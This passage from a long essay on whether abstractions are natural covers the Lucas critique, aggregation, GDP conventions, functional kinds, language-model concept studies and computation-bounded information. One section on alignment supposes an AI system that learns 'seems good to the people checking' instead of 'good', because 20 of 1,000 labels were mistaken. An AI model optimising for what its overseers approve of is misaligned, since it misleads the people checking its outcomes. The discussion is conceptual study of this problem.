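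Expectations also affect how firms respond to a tax credit for buying machines. The standard estimates of such a credit's effect assumed that firms would treat it as permanent, but a firm that expects it to end soon has an extra reason to buy now. Lucas considered a credit that typically lasts one year and then disappears for five. With a cost of capital of 14% a year and machines that lose 15% of their value annually, he calculated that introducing the credit would increase the stock of machines firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard estimate. He expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller after accounting for delays in ordering and delivery.

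Gas laws also have limits, and helium departs from the simplest one at very high pressure. But helium atoms have no expectations that could change how they behave. At constant temperature, doubling the volume halves the pressure, however often an engineer does it and whether or not anyone announces it beforehand. The relationship between inflation and output, by contrast, held under one policy and failed under another because it depended partly on what people knew about the policy.

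Lucas accepted that the models of the time forecast well over a few quarters. A summary can therefore be good for prediction but useless for choosing a policy. Mutual information can't distinguish such a summary from one that is good for both, because it measures how closely inflation and output moved together under the policy in force. In the imaginary economy, adding expected inflation to the summary restores closure, much as adding the temperature of the walls did for the stone-walled room. But the economist must then explain how people form expectations, which is much harder than measuring the temperature of a wall.

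### Looking for something that policy leaves alone

Lucas's remedy was to model people's decisions and calculate how those decisions would change with the policy. Tastes and technology should stay roughly the same when a central bank changes its behaviour. In the example, tastes and technology determine how readily sellers shift production from one year to another. Lucas expected that readiness to be fairly stable, while the share θ depends on policy. The method works only for policies that follow a rule people understand, because an economist can't predict reactions to a policy that the public can't predict. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses must take them "into their confidence."

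Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) insisted in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* that whether economists have found such stable quantities is an empirical question. They tested equations for American inflation and output from 1966 to 1997, looking for shifts around 1979, 1982 and 1987, when the Federal Reserve changed its leadership or methods. Some equations that economists had derived from people's plans and expectations were less stable than simple ones that used only past values, and also fitted the data less well. The simple inflation equation accounted for 81% of the variation, while the forward-looking one accounted for essentially none. A model of rational decisions can still be wrong about what people want or how they form expectations.

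Hurtado, in *DSGE models and the Lucas critique*, asked whether a modern DSGE model would have given better advice in the 1970s. Most of its parameters drifted as new data arrived, including those meant to describe technology and tastes, such as capital's share in production and the response of work to wages. After the monetary expansion of the early 1970s, the model would have behaved much like an old-style Phillips curve.

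The evidence on how much the critique matters in practice is also mixed. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) cites one study that found its importance modest and another that found the usual test too weak to detect it in small samples. A successful policy can also hide the relation it exploits. In a house with a good thermostat, the boiler burns more fuel on cold days while the indoor temperature barely changes, so a plot of fuel against temperature would suggest that fuel has no effect on warmth. Similarly, Vansteenberghe reports an argument that the measured Phillips curve flattens as a central bank gets better at stabilising inflation. Data from one policy regime can't show that a parameter would survive a change of regime, and even a parameter that survived past changes might not survive the next.

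Economists have offered partial replies to the Lucas critique. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, proved that in a broad family of linear models, an economist can predict the effects of a new policy rule from the measured effects, under the old rule, of surprise changes in current policy and surprise news about future policy. The proof requires that policy influence people only through the path they expect for a variable such as the interest rate. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) calls a related result "a scope condition rather than a resolution of the Lucas critique", because it matters whether people see an intervention as a deviation within a stable regime or as a new regime.

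*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) discusses another argument, that modest interventions are safe because the public would be slow to notice a change. This is plausible for a small change in interest rates, but it doesn't apply to a government that wants to triple average inflation. The summary of a gas works over a wide range of waiting times and regions. A social summary may likewise work over a range of policies, and the size of that range depends partly on what people notice.

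### Totals that leave out too much

A total can fail to determine what people do even if nobody pays attention to it. Suppose two households have a combined income of $100. The first spends 80% of its income on bread and the second spends 20%. If the first household has $80 of the income, the two households together spend $68 on bread, and if it has $20, they spend $32. Combined income would determine the demand for bread only if both households spent the same share of each extra dollar on it.

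Wentworth told AXRP that he met the same difficulty in financial markets. A group of traders might begin with 100 shares each of Apple and Google and end with 150 of each. Depending on which trades brought them there, they might then be willing to exchange one Apple share for one Google share, or two for one. This is because the trades affect how much of the wealth is held by people who prefer Apple. Nobody can make a sure profit from such a market, yet it does not behave like a single investor with fixed preferences. The group's total holdings leave out the distribution of wealth, which might take a long list to describe.

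Theorems from the 1970s show how serious this problem can be in principle. The excess demand for a good is the amount people want to buy at given prices minus the amount they want to sell. Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, proved that even if every individual makes the best choice available, total excess demand for one good can follow any polynomial over some range of prices. Tohmé (2006), in *Rolf Mantel and the Computability of General Equilibria*, describes the more general theorem that came from work by Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gerard Debreu. Only three properties of individual behaviour are certain to carry over to the totals: demand changes smoothly with prices, only relative prices matter, and the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell.

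For example, the excess demand for a good at price p could be

−(p − 1)(p − 2)(p − 3).

This is zero at prices of 1, 2 and 3, so the market could balance at any of them. If buyers bid the price up during a shortage and sellers cut it during a surplus, a price that starts at 1.9 will fall to 1, and a price that starts at 2.1 will rise to 3. The same people with the same possessions can end up with very different prices.

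Tohmé concludes that prices do not convey all the relevant information about an economy, because a "mock" economy with different people could produce the same aggregate demand. That alone is a weak objection, since many different microstates of a gas also share a temperature. A stronger objection is that adding up rational choices constrains aggregate demand so little, whereas averaging over colliding atoms leads to a definite gas law. However, the theorem relies on inventing people with whatever tastes and possessions the result requires. Aggregate demand in a real population may be much more regular, but economists would have to establish this by studying that population's tastes and incomes.

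A similar problem arises in the many economic models that treat a country's output as a function of two totals, labour and capital. Capital includes things as different as tractors and computers, which can be added together only by value, and their value depends on wages and interest rates. In the 1950s and 1960s, economists in Cambridge, England, argued with others in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about whether a single quantity of capital exists.

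In a 1966 example, Paul Samuelson compared two ways to make a bottle of champagne. The first takes 7 units of labour two years before the champagne is ready. The second takes 2 units three years before and 6 units one year before. If r is the interest rate and x = 1 + r, the first method costs 7x² and the second costs 2x³ + 6x, measured in wages. The first is cheaper when the interest rate is below 50%, the second between 50% and 100%, and the first again above 100%. If one method used more capital than the other, a rising interest rate should make firms abandon it once and never return to it.

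Baqaee and Farhi (2018), in *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, judge that the English side won this argument but arguably failed to change how economists work. Nearly all standard models kept the function, partly because it has only one or two adjustable numbers and the critics offered no convenient replacement. Baqaee and Farhi show that a function for the whole economy does exist if it lists as many kinds of capital and labour as necessary, if taxes, monopolies and the like do not distort markets, and if people at every level of income buy goods in the same proportions. Even then, its form depends on which firms supply which others, so they calculate it from details about firms instead of assuming it. Felipe and Fisher (2003), in *Aggregation in Production Functions*, call the aggregation problems "insurmountable".

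The two-variable version is therefore a useful approximation with weak foundations. Economists adopted it largely for convenience, so its popularity is little evidence that capital is a natural quantity.

### What counts as production

GDP uses market prices to add up very different things, but someone first has to decide which activities to include. GDP excludes parents' unpaid care of their own children, so if two neighbours start paying each other $10,000 a year to look after each other's children, GDP rises by $20,000, although the children receive the same amount of care. International accounting rules include food that a family grows for itself but exclude the work of cooking it.

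GDP includes the rent that tenants pay, and statisticians add an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. Without this imputed rent, GDP would fall whenever a tenant bought the house they were living in. The rule is sensible, but the same reasoning would support counting unpaid cooking and childcare. The accounts leave these out mainly because they are hard to value and would obscure the changes in market activity that governments want to follow.

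The rules for measuring GDP also change. The 2025 System of National Accounts, the latest international standard, treats data as an asset that firms produce. Suppose a shop pays its staff $5 million a year to record and organise what customers buy, for its own later use. The previous standard treated much of this work only as a cost of running the shop, but now the shop has also produced an asset, which statisticians would value at roughly what it cost to produce. Measured GDP rises by up to $5 million, even though everyone does the same work as before.

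Ghana shows how large such effects can be. In November 2010, its statistical service replaced national accounts based on the economy's structure in 1993 with accounts based on its structure in 2006. These used better sources and gave more weight to activities that had grown greatly, such as telecommunications. The change raised estimated GDP by more than 60%, or about $13 billion, without making Ghanaians any richer, and Ghana moved from the World Bank's low-income group to its lower-middle-income group.

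Part of this revision corrected an error, because the old accounts had missed activity that their own rules should have included. When statisticians change how they treat data or childcare, though, the old and new figures can both be correct under their own rules. Counting unpaid work could even change which of two countries has the larger economy, which a mere change of units, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, could not do. GDP growth over a year or two usually depends less on these conventions than the level of GDP does, because most conventions affect the years being compared in the same way. This makes short-run growth a better candidate for a natural summary than the total. But the level still has consequences, since lenders use income groups to decide which countries can borrow cheaply.

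### Measures that alter what they measure

A measure is reflexive when people change their behaviour because they know about it, and the measure changes as a result. The philosopher Ian Hacking studied the same process in classifications of people and called it a looping effect. His best-known example is multiple personality, which a few psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. In his 2006 essay *Making Up People*, Hacking describes how more and more unhappy people then showed the symptoms. The first patients had two or three personalities each, but within a decade the average was 17. Better recognition of the condition by doctors could explain a rise in diagnoses, but it less easily explains the change in symptoms.

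Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described a related problem in 1975, when central banks were trying to control inflation by targeting the money supply. According to Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. For example, a school test's scores might reflect ability plus some luck. If ability varies among pupils by about 10 points and luck by about 3, a score gives about 1.8 bits of information about ability. Then universities begin to select students by their scores, and some families pay for coaching that raises the score without raising ability. If the effect of coaching also varies by about 10 points and is unrelated to ability, a score gives less than 0.5 bits, even though the test and the pupils' ability have not changed.

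A measure can stay valid after people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses forecasts that influence what they predict. A published forecasting model is stable if it is the best model for the distribution of outcomes that results once people have reacted to it. A simple way to look for a stable model is to publish one, collect the new data, fit the model again and repeat.

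They proved that this procedure settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is how far outcomes shift when the model changes by one unit, γ is how sharply the forecasting loss curves around its best value, and β is how strongly a change in the data can alter the slope of that loss. The condition requires that people not react too strongly to the model.

For example, suppose a road authority forecasts how many cars will use a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is high, so that the actual number is 6,000 minus half the forecast. If the authority forecasts 6,000 cars, 3,000 arrive. If it then uses each count as its next forecast, the following counts are 4,500, 3,750 and 4,125. They approach 4,000, the forecast that is still correct after drivers respond to it. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is less than 1, which holds here because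 ε is 0.5.

If drivers react three times as strongly, so that the number of cars is 10,000 minus 1.5 times the forecast, 4,000 is still a self-consistent forecast, but repeated fitting will not reach it. A forecast of 4,100 brings 3,850 cars, a forecast of 3,850 then brings 4,225, and the errors keep growing. The authority could still find the right figure by working out how drivers react. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

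This is a good reply to the claim that reflexivity makes social prediction impossible, but a weaker defence of natural summaries. When people react strongly to forecasts, more than one forecast can be stable. If depositors believe a forecast that 5% of them will withdraw their money from a bank, about 5% may do so, but if they believe a forecast of 90%, about 90% may rush to withdraw before the bank runs out, so either forecast could prove accurate. A stable forecast can also be unwelcome. In Lucas's example, 6% inflation that everyone expects is stable but does not raise output.

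People can also make a category more natural by acting on it. A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post suggested that an unnatural abstraction can become natural if sufficiently influential agents use it, because others then need it to predict things far away, and Wentworth agreed. Money is the most familiar example, but an arbitrary cutoff can become natural in the same way. In England, a child born on 31 August normally belongs to a different school year from a child born the next day. The cutoff doesn't mark any change in children's development, but it helps predict who their classmates will be and when they will sit national exams, even decades after someone chose it.

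Wentworth remarked in the AXRP interview that social pressure pushes some words to be bad abstractions, especially in politics. If people gain by adjusting a word's meaning to cover their opponents or exclude their friends, listeners will learn less from it about the thing described and more about the speaker.

Wentworth's agreement makes the hypothesis easier to defend for social concepts. But the school-year boundary, like the sequence of a genome, is a product of history that nobody could work out from physics alone. An observer who wants to make predictions about English schoolchildren needs that boundary, whatever their other interests, and has to learn a different one for Scotland, where it falls at the end of February.

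## Can concepts defined by use or value be physical summaries?

The boundary between English school years matters because people act on it, and many everyday objects are likewise defined by how people use them. A sundial, a pendulum clock and a quartz watch are all clocks, but they have almost nothing in common in how they are built. The sundial has no moving parts. The pendulum clock has a swinging weight, and each swing takes one second if the pendulum is about 99 cm long. The quartz watch contains a crystal that usually vibrates 32,768 times a second, and a circuit that halves this rate fifteen times to produce one pulse per second.

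All three correlate with the time of day. If someone checks them at a random moment during twelve hours of sunshine, each shows which hour it is, give or take the sundial's errors. Each provides the same information, about 3.6 bits, so the hour is an approximate natural latent between their readings. But knowing the hour doesn't explain what makes something a clock. A tree's shadow also shows the hour to anyone who has studied it, though a tree is not a clock, and a watch that stopped last year is still a watch even though it gives no information about the hour.

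The stopped watch seems to differ from the tree in what people made it for and what they do with it. If so, it is unclear how a summary of the objects' own physical states could pick out the clocks.

### Money, jade and sundials

A kind is multiply realizable if things with very different physical structures can belong to it. In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) argued that sciences such as economics and psychology deal largely with such kinds. One example is money, the subject of Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. If two coins buy the same amount but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other. Money can be strings of shell beads, dollar bills or a signature on a check. Each payment is a physical event, but a physical description of all payments would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated conditions joined by "or". It would also have to cover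 every form of money that could ever exist.

Fodor concluded that economics has its own kinds because of how the world is put together, not because particles are too small to see. If economists defined a separate kind for each physical form of money, they would have no general laws to state. This would fit the natural abstraction hypothesis, since a summary could be a feature of the world without matching any category in physics.

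Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, drew a less welcome conclusion from the same facts. Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose millions of jade samples have all been green, but all turn out to be jadeite. The samples would be no evidence that nephrite is green, so "jade is green" is really two laws, one for each mineral. Kim argues that pain may be like jade if humans, reptiles and Martians feel it through different mechanisms. In that case, an experiment showing that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious would give no reason to expect the same of Martians.

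Clocks seem rather like jade. A typical quartz watch loses about two seconds a day at freezing point, but testing quartz watches wouldn't show how sundials behave in winter. All working clocks indicate the time, but that is true by definition rather than a discovery about them.

Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, replies that the members of such kinds are rarely so different. Physical laws limit what can do a complicated job. A teacup can't think, for example, and an eye needs a transparent part that lets light in without scrambling it. Evolution, learning and deliberate design also push unrelated things towards similar solutions. A clock, for example, needs a process that runs at a predictable rate and some way to read it. But Block admits that design and evolution alone usually produce shallow similarities. He writes that "there are no deep scientific laws of pens", although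 pens share features such as not dissolving in their own ink.

Copying gives a better reason to expect that artifacts will be alike. The philosopher Ruth Millikan uses the example of a car, the 1969 Plymouth Valiant, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*. Every Valiant came from the same plan and similar machines, so a mechanic who has worked on a few can predict that the next one's fenders will rust before the rest of the body. Chairs also form a kind, though a looser one, because designers fit them to human bodies and usually copy earlier chairs. Clockmakers probably copied the direction of a clock's hands from the shadow on sundials in the Northern Hemisphere, so someone who had seen only those sundials could guess which way the hands would turn.

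These kinds resemble a species of oak, whose members are alike because they inherited the same DNA from common ancestors. But if a kind's members must be linked by copying, a timekeeper that Martians had invented independently would not belong to the same kind as our clocks, however well it kept time. Millikan similarly concludes that no single empirical science of psychology could cover humans, Martians and intelligent robots, unless the robots' designers had copied their design principles from humans or Martians.

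### A heart that no longer pumps

A heart too diseased to pump is still a heart, just as a stopped watch is still a watch. This is a problem for accounts that define function only by what a thing does now. *Rethinking Biological Functions* traces one such account, the causal-role account, to the philosopher Robert Cummins. On this account, a function is any role a part plays in a larger system. The heart's functions then include sending pressure waves through the arteries as well as pumping blood, and a heart that can do neither has lost both.

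The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) also defines function by history. Roughly, a heart has the function of pumping because it is a copy of earlier hearts, which helped to spread the genes for hearts by pumping. The pressure waves that hearts make did not help to spread those genes, so they are a side effect. A thing can also get its function from whatever produced it. This covers new inventions, such as the first can opener, even if it never opened a can.

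Suppose scattered molecules came together by chance to form an exact double of you. Millikan accepts that, under this definition, the organ in its chest would pump blood but have no function, because it would not be a copy of anything. You and your double would have the same microstate, and anything computed from a microstate must have the same value for both of you. So if Millikan is right, having a function is not a macrovariable of the body.

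The body's present structure can still be excellent evidence of function. As Millikan points out, nothing nearly as complicated as the double has ever formed by accident. A heart's structure indicates its function much as litmus paper turning red indicates an acid, even though turning litmus red is not what makes something an acid. A pathologist can therefore recognise a diseased heart without investigating its owner's ancestors. Natural latents need only a reliable statistical link of this kind, so they still work even though an accidental double is conceivable. Simple artifacts are a more serious problem. An upright metal rod in a lawn could be part of a sundial or a support for a plant, and an engineer could not find out which by examining the rod alone.

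### Adding the makers and users

A defender of natural latents can reply that the rod alone is too small a system to consider. Someone put it in the lawn, perhaps after ordering a sundial, and the family may use its shadow to tell the time. The information that the rod is a sundial might then be redundant across these people and records such as the order, even though it is not in the rod.

Suppose a new object in a town square is equally likely to be a public clock or an ornament. If it is a clock, 30% of passers-by compare it with their own watch or phone. If it is an ornament, 5% look up and then check the time anyway. An observer who watches 100 passers-by can tell which it is with an error rate below one in a thousand. If the passers-by act independently once we know what the object is, then "clock or ornament" is an approximate natural latent between any two groups of 100, whether the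 object contains a pendulum or a crystal.

The same approach works for broken clocks, because their owners wind them, take them for repair or warn visitors not to trust them. It also answers part of Kim's objection, because someone who has studied people with sundials can correctly predict some things about people with watches, such as that they will check their watches before an appointment and distrust a reading that disagrees with all the others.

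A drawback of widening the system in this way is that the natural latent now summarises a population, of which the clock is only a small part. If everyone in the town forgot how to read the clock, it would stop being a clock in this sense, even though its atoms hadn't changed. A box of helium would keep its temperature even if every engineer forgot what temperature was. The result also depends on which people the observer includes. Museum visitors don't use an antique pocket watch to tell the time, so their behaviour alone would put it in the same category as the museum's paintings. To classify it correctly, the observer must include its maker and first owner.

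Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, argues that because artifacts depend on human beliefs and intentions, people have a special authority about their own kinds of artifact, which protects them from some forms of ignorance and error. People could be completely wrong about what jade is made of, but it is hard to see how all clockmakers could be wrong about what clocks are for. Outside observers would lack this authority and need to study people as well as clocks. Clocks are still real, since minds are part of the world, but this dependence on people limits claim (c), that capable observers will use the summary, to observers who need to predict what people do.

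### Poison, accuracy and jokes

A commenter on Wentworth's account of chaos argued that it does not explain many ordinary adjectives, such as "poisonous". A poison in a sealed box isn't harming anyone, so the word describes what would happen if someone ate it. It also assumes a level of detail that shows whether the person is dead but not which organs failed. Natural latents can probably handle this case if we include the eater in the system. Samples of the same poison have similar effects on different people, so one poisoning helps to predict the next. The resulting summary describes the substance and the eater together, since an amount of chocolate that is harmless to a person can kill a dog.

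"Accurate" is harder to treat as a physical summary. The commenter imagines a document about an ancient event that left very little other evidence. A historian can count the letters in the document and act differently depending on whether the number is odd or even, so the number can affect the future. But if no evidence of the event survives, even a brilliant historian can't make anything depend on whether the document is accurate, because no usable information about its accuracy is available anywhere. People still easily understand what it would mean for the document to be accurate. Words like "surreal" and "humorous" raise a similar problem, since a physical summary of a page might include its weight and where the ink is densest, but not whether the page is funny.

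Wentworth answers that such words involve models of models. Saying that a tree is 8 metres tall requires only a model of the tree, but saying that its height next year is unpredictable also requires a model of how well the first model matches the tree. Wentworth expects "unpredictable" to still summarise information relevant elsewhere, but that information is about a class of models and how they relate to the things they represent.

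This works fairly well for "accurate". People can learn the concept from the many maps, clocks and witnesses they can check, then apply it to a document they can't. Any agent that relies on reports from others will need something similar, whatever its goals. The case for "humorous" is weaker. If half an audience laughs at a joke, the other half probably will too, so the joke's effect on that audience is redundant in the same way as the public clock's use. But a different audience may not laugh at all, and Wentworth's reply covers accuracy and predictability but doesn't explain humour.

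### Love and the architecture of a mind

A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* accepts that natural abstractions exist, but makes an exception for concepts that depend on how a particular mind is built. "Love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" may be natural for humans and less natural for AI systems. Wentworth's plan is to look through an AI system's internal concepts for a good goal and then redirect the system's planning towards it, which can't work if the system has no such concept.

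On the opposite view, any good model of people must contain something like love. Suppose a system has to predict who will visit a patient in hospital every day, who will move abroad to be with whom, and who will still be grieving ten years after a death. What someone does for another person this year is a good predictor of what they will do next year, and love accounts for much of the connection. If love were a natural latent between the two years, then by Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, any system that made the same predictions, and whose variables accounted for the whole connection, would have variables that determine love, even if the system had never loved anyone.

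This argument is convincing for large differences, such as between love and indifference. It is less convincing for finer ones, because love is unlikely to be the only thing that connects what people do for each other from one year to the next. Duty, habit and shared money also connect it. A system could therefore predict people's behavior well using a mixture of these variables that doesn't match any human word.

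### What language models share with people

Experiments with language models provide some evidence about which human concepts an artificial system acquires. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models which of three objects was least like the other two. They collected 4.7 million judgments about objects drawn from a set of 1,854, and could predict these choices well by describing each object with 66 numbers. Most of the numbers had an interpretable meaning, and the objects formed clusters similar to those in human judgments.

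Other studies found larger differences between people and language models. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, compared how people and models rated about 4,400 words. The ratings agreed most on qualities such as how emotional a word is, less on how much people experience the thing through their senses, and least on how much it involves moving parts of the body. Models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on visual qualities. Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments on 34 categories. The models' categories broadly matched human ones, but the models poorly reproduced finer distinctions, such as how typical people consider each member of a category.

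The agreement is weak evidence that these concepts are natural, because the models learned from text that people wrote using human categories. This is close to what Millikan means by copying. Two students who learned biology from the same textbook would also classify animals alike, whether or not the textbook was right. The disagreement about bodily qualities is more interesting, because we would expect it if some concepts depend on having a human body. But people may simply write less about how things feel to handle. The gap may also have narrowed, since the models in these studies were much weaker than those of late 2026. The studies mostly concern objects and word meanings, so they provide little evidence about values.

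### Representing a value and being moved by it

A system could have an excellent concept of love without caring about anyone. For example, a swindler who courts lonely people online may predict their feelings better than their friends can, and use those predictions to take their money. In the discussion of *The Plan − 2025 Update*, another commenter draws a related distinction between a system that includes human value concepts and one in which engineers can point at those concepts. Building an AI system more like a human mind would make it more likely to include the concepts, but not more likely that engineers could point at them, which the commenter thinks a good outcome requires.

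Picking out the right concept is difficult partly because similar concepts may be natural too. Suppose engineers ask people to label 1,000 outcomes as good or bad, and they mistake 20 bad outcomes for good ones. The concept "good" then matches 980 of the labels, while "seems good to the people checking" matches all 1,000. Both concepts could be natural latents, and a method that selects whichever best matches the labels will select the wrong one.

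Once engineers had found the right concept, they would still have to make the system act on it. One commenter doubts that this would be possible even in a human. The commenter's example is editing the brain of a clever person who will spend fifty years alone on a well-supplied desert island, so that they devote much of that time to one hard problem in number theory. An edit could plausibly make them work on the problem for ten minutes. But over fifty years they would keep asking why they were doing it, and an edit that stopped such questions would probably also make them worse at mathematics. Another commenter replies that people can plan for goals they don't have almost as well as for their own, so the ability to plan must be easy to redirect. That is good evidence for the ten-minute case but much weaker for the fifty-year one.

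Human values also change as people learn and reflect. The commenter who raised the example of love argues that the direction of change depends on how human minds are built, so an AI that started with human values might develop them differently. A sufficiently good model of people could perhaps predict what they would come to value, but the AI would still need a reason to act on that prediction. Natural latents can't provide one, because mediation and redundancy concern only the information a variable gives about the parts of a system.

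## How far does the best summary depend on computing power?

Neither mediation nor redundancy depends on how hard a variable is to calculate. The argument from chaos is about observers with imprecise measurements. An observer with perfect data and a slow computer has a different problem, because the data may determine an answer that takes too long to work out. *Abstractions are not Natural* points out that an observer with perfect data and unlimited computing power wouldn't need a summary. It remains open whether observers with different amounts of computing power would choose the same summary.

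### A shared cause that nobody can find

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, called a seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose a generator turns a seed of 128 random bits into a million bits, which we split into two halves. The seed meets both conditions for a natural latent. Anyone who knows the seed can produce both halves, so neither half gives any further information about the other. Redundancy also holds, because there are so many more strings of 500,000 bits than seeds that two seeds will almost certainly never produce the same half. Each half therefore determines the seed, and the halves have 128 bits of mutual information.

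The seed has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Designers of good generators aim to leave no method that is much faster. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. To an observer who can't find the seed, the halves look like two unrelated series of coin tosses, and the only usable summary of what they share is an empty one.

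Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They assume a secure generator and an observer whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. To that observer, a pseudorandom string has almost as many bits of uncertainty as digits, although its true uncertainty is only the length of the seed. The theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer, so it gives no exact figure for 128 bits.

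The example is consistent with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about translation between two agents, which covers only agents who make the same predictions. Suppose Alice has unlimited computing power and Bob does not. After reading the first half, Alice can predict every bit of the second, while Bob can only guess, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. But the example does imply that a variable can be a perfect natural latent even if no real mind will ever use it. Claim (c), that capable observers will use the summary, therefore also requires that they have enough computing power to calculate it.

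Most of the physical summaries discussed so far meet this condition easily. The energy of a gas is a sum, the direction of a magnet is the direction most of its spins point, and a thermometer averages over billions of atoms without any calculation. Spin glasses are harder, because no known efficient method always finds the lowest-energy arrangement of a three-dimensional spin glass, even when every force in it is known.

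### Information that an observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure of information that takes an observer's limits into account. They begin with a set V of allowed predictors, such as all those that run on a certain computer in under a minute. A predictor that gave probability p to what actually happened has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. Let H_V(Y|X) be the average surprise of the best allowed predictor of Y that sees X, and H_V(Y) that of the best one that sees nothing. The V-information, or usable information, from X to Y is

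I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals the mutual information.

For example, let X be a pair of fair coins and let Y be whether they match. X gives one bit of mutual information about Y. Suppose each allowed predictor can look at only one coin. One coin alone doesn't help predict Y, so the usable information is zero. Now someone compares the coins and replaces the second with a card that reads "same" or "different". A predictor that looks at the card gets Y right every time. The usable information rises to one bit, while the mutual information stays at one bit.

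Xu and colleagues use the example of decrypting an intercepted message. They describe the gain in usable information as a violation of the data processing inequality, the rule that processing data can't increase its mutual information with anything else. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more carefully that processing creates no new information but makes existing information more usable.

The Telephone Theorem relies on the data processing inequality, which usable information can violate. Suppose a computer receives a very large number in January and displays its prime factors in December. An observer with one hour of computing time gets far more usable information about the factors from the computer in December than in January. Usable information can rise as well as fall along a line of layers, so it need not level off.

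Usable information also depends on direction. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is very hard for ordinary computers, as far as anyone knows. The primes therefore give more usable information about the product than the product gives about the primes. Mutual information is the same in both directions, and the proof that natural latents are unique relies on properties like this one, so the proof may not hold if usable information replaces mutual information.

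### Structure that depends on the time allowed

Finzi and colleagues divide what a limited observer finds in data into structure and randomness. Among all the programs P that run within a time limit, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data X given the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is called the data's epiplexity, meaning its learnable structure, and the second is called its time-bounded entropy. A million fair coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can describe them as fair tosses. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

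They tested the idea on elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells, in which a cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, numbered 0 to 255. The team trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models soon predicted perfectly. Under rule 30 they learned essentially nothing, as if the result were random. Under rule 54 they improved slowly and acquired a lot of structure.

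The models were given the exact value of every cell in the starting row, so measurement error did not contribute to this. An ordinary program could predict the result of rule 30 perfectly with 64 × 48 = 3,072 single-cell updates. The result was random only for a network that had to predict it without computing the steps in between.

Rule 54 is the most interesting case for natural abstractions. It produces small patterns, called gliders, that travel along the row and collide. An observer with enough computing power can ignore them, since the shortest program applies the rule again and again. An observer with less has to recognise the gliders and know what happens when they meet, which takes a longer program. In a further experiment, Finzi and colleagues found that models without the computing power for the step-by-step method extracted more structure. They measured only the amount of structure,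 so the result doesn't prove that the models represented gliders.

If this interpretation is right, "glider" is a natural concept for observers with enough computing power to learn it but not enough to do without it on a row this short. On a larger grid or over a longer time, more powerful observers would presumably run short of computing power too and start to need the concept. A superintelligence might therefore share our concepts for some systems and predict others by direct calculation.

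The order in which an observer receives the data can also matter. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games. Models given the final position before the moves learned more structure than models given the moves first, except when the computing budget was small.

### Simple rules for large blocks

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can predict it much faster than running it step by step, and suggests that such processes explain why complex systems are so hard to understand. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, reply that physicists usually want only coarse information, which may be predictable even when the details are not.

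Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this on all 256 elementary automata in a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. They grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block one of a smaller set of labels, and looked for a rule that would predict the later labels from the present ones alone, exactly and for every possible starting row. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules, including some whose details look random. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the equivalent rules made by swapping left and right, black and white, or both. They suspect that a search with more computing power would succeed for these as well.

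The behaviour of Rule 146 looks random. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Working through the combinations shows that three adjacent black cells can come only from five adjacent black cells one step earlier, and therefore from nine three steps earlier. Suppose the row is divided into blocks of three, and a block is called full if all its cells are black. A block will be full three steps from now if and only if it and both neighbouring blocks are full now. One can therefore forecast the full blocks forever, knowing only which blocks are full now.

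This forecast is exact, but it soon contains almost no information. If the starting row is random, a block has one chance in 512 of being full after three steps and one in 32,768 after six. Rule 110's summary contains even less information. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no general method can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. But it never produces a certain pattern of five cells, so one can safely predict that no block will contain that pattern after the first step. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that this prediction is trivial.

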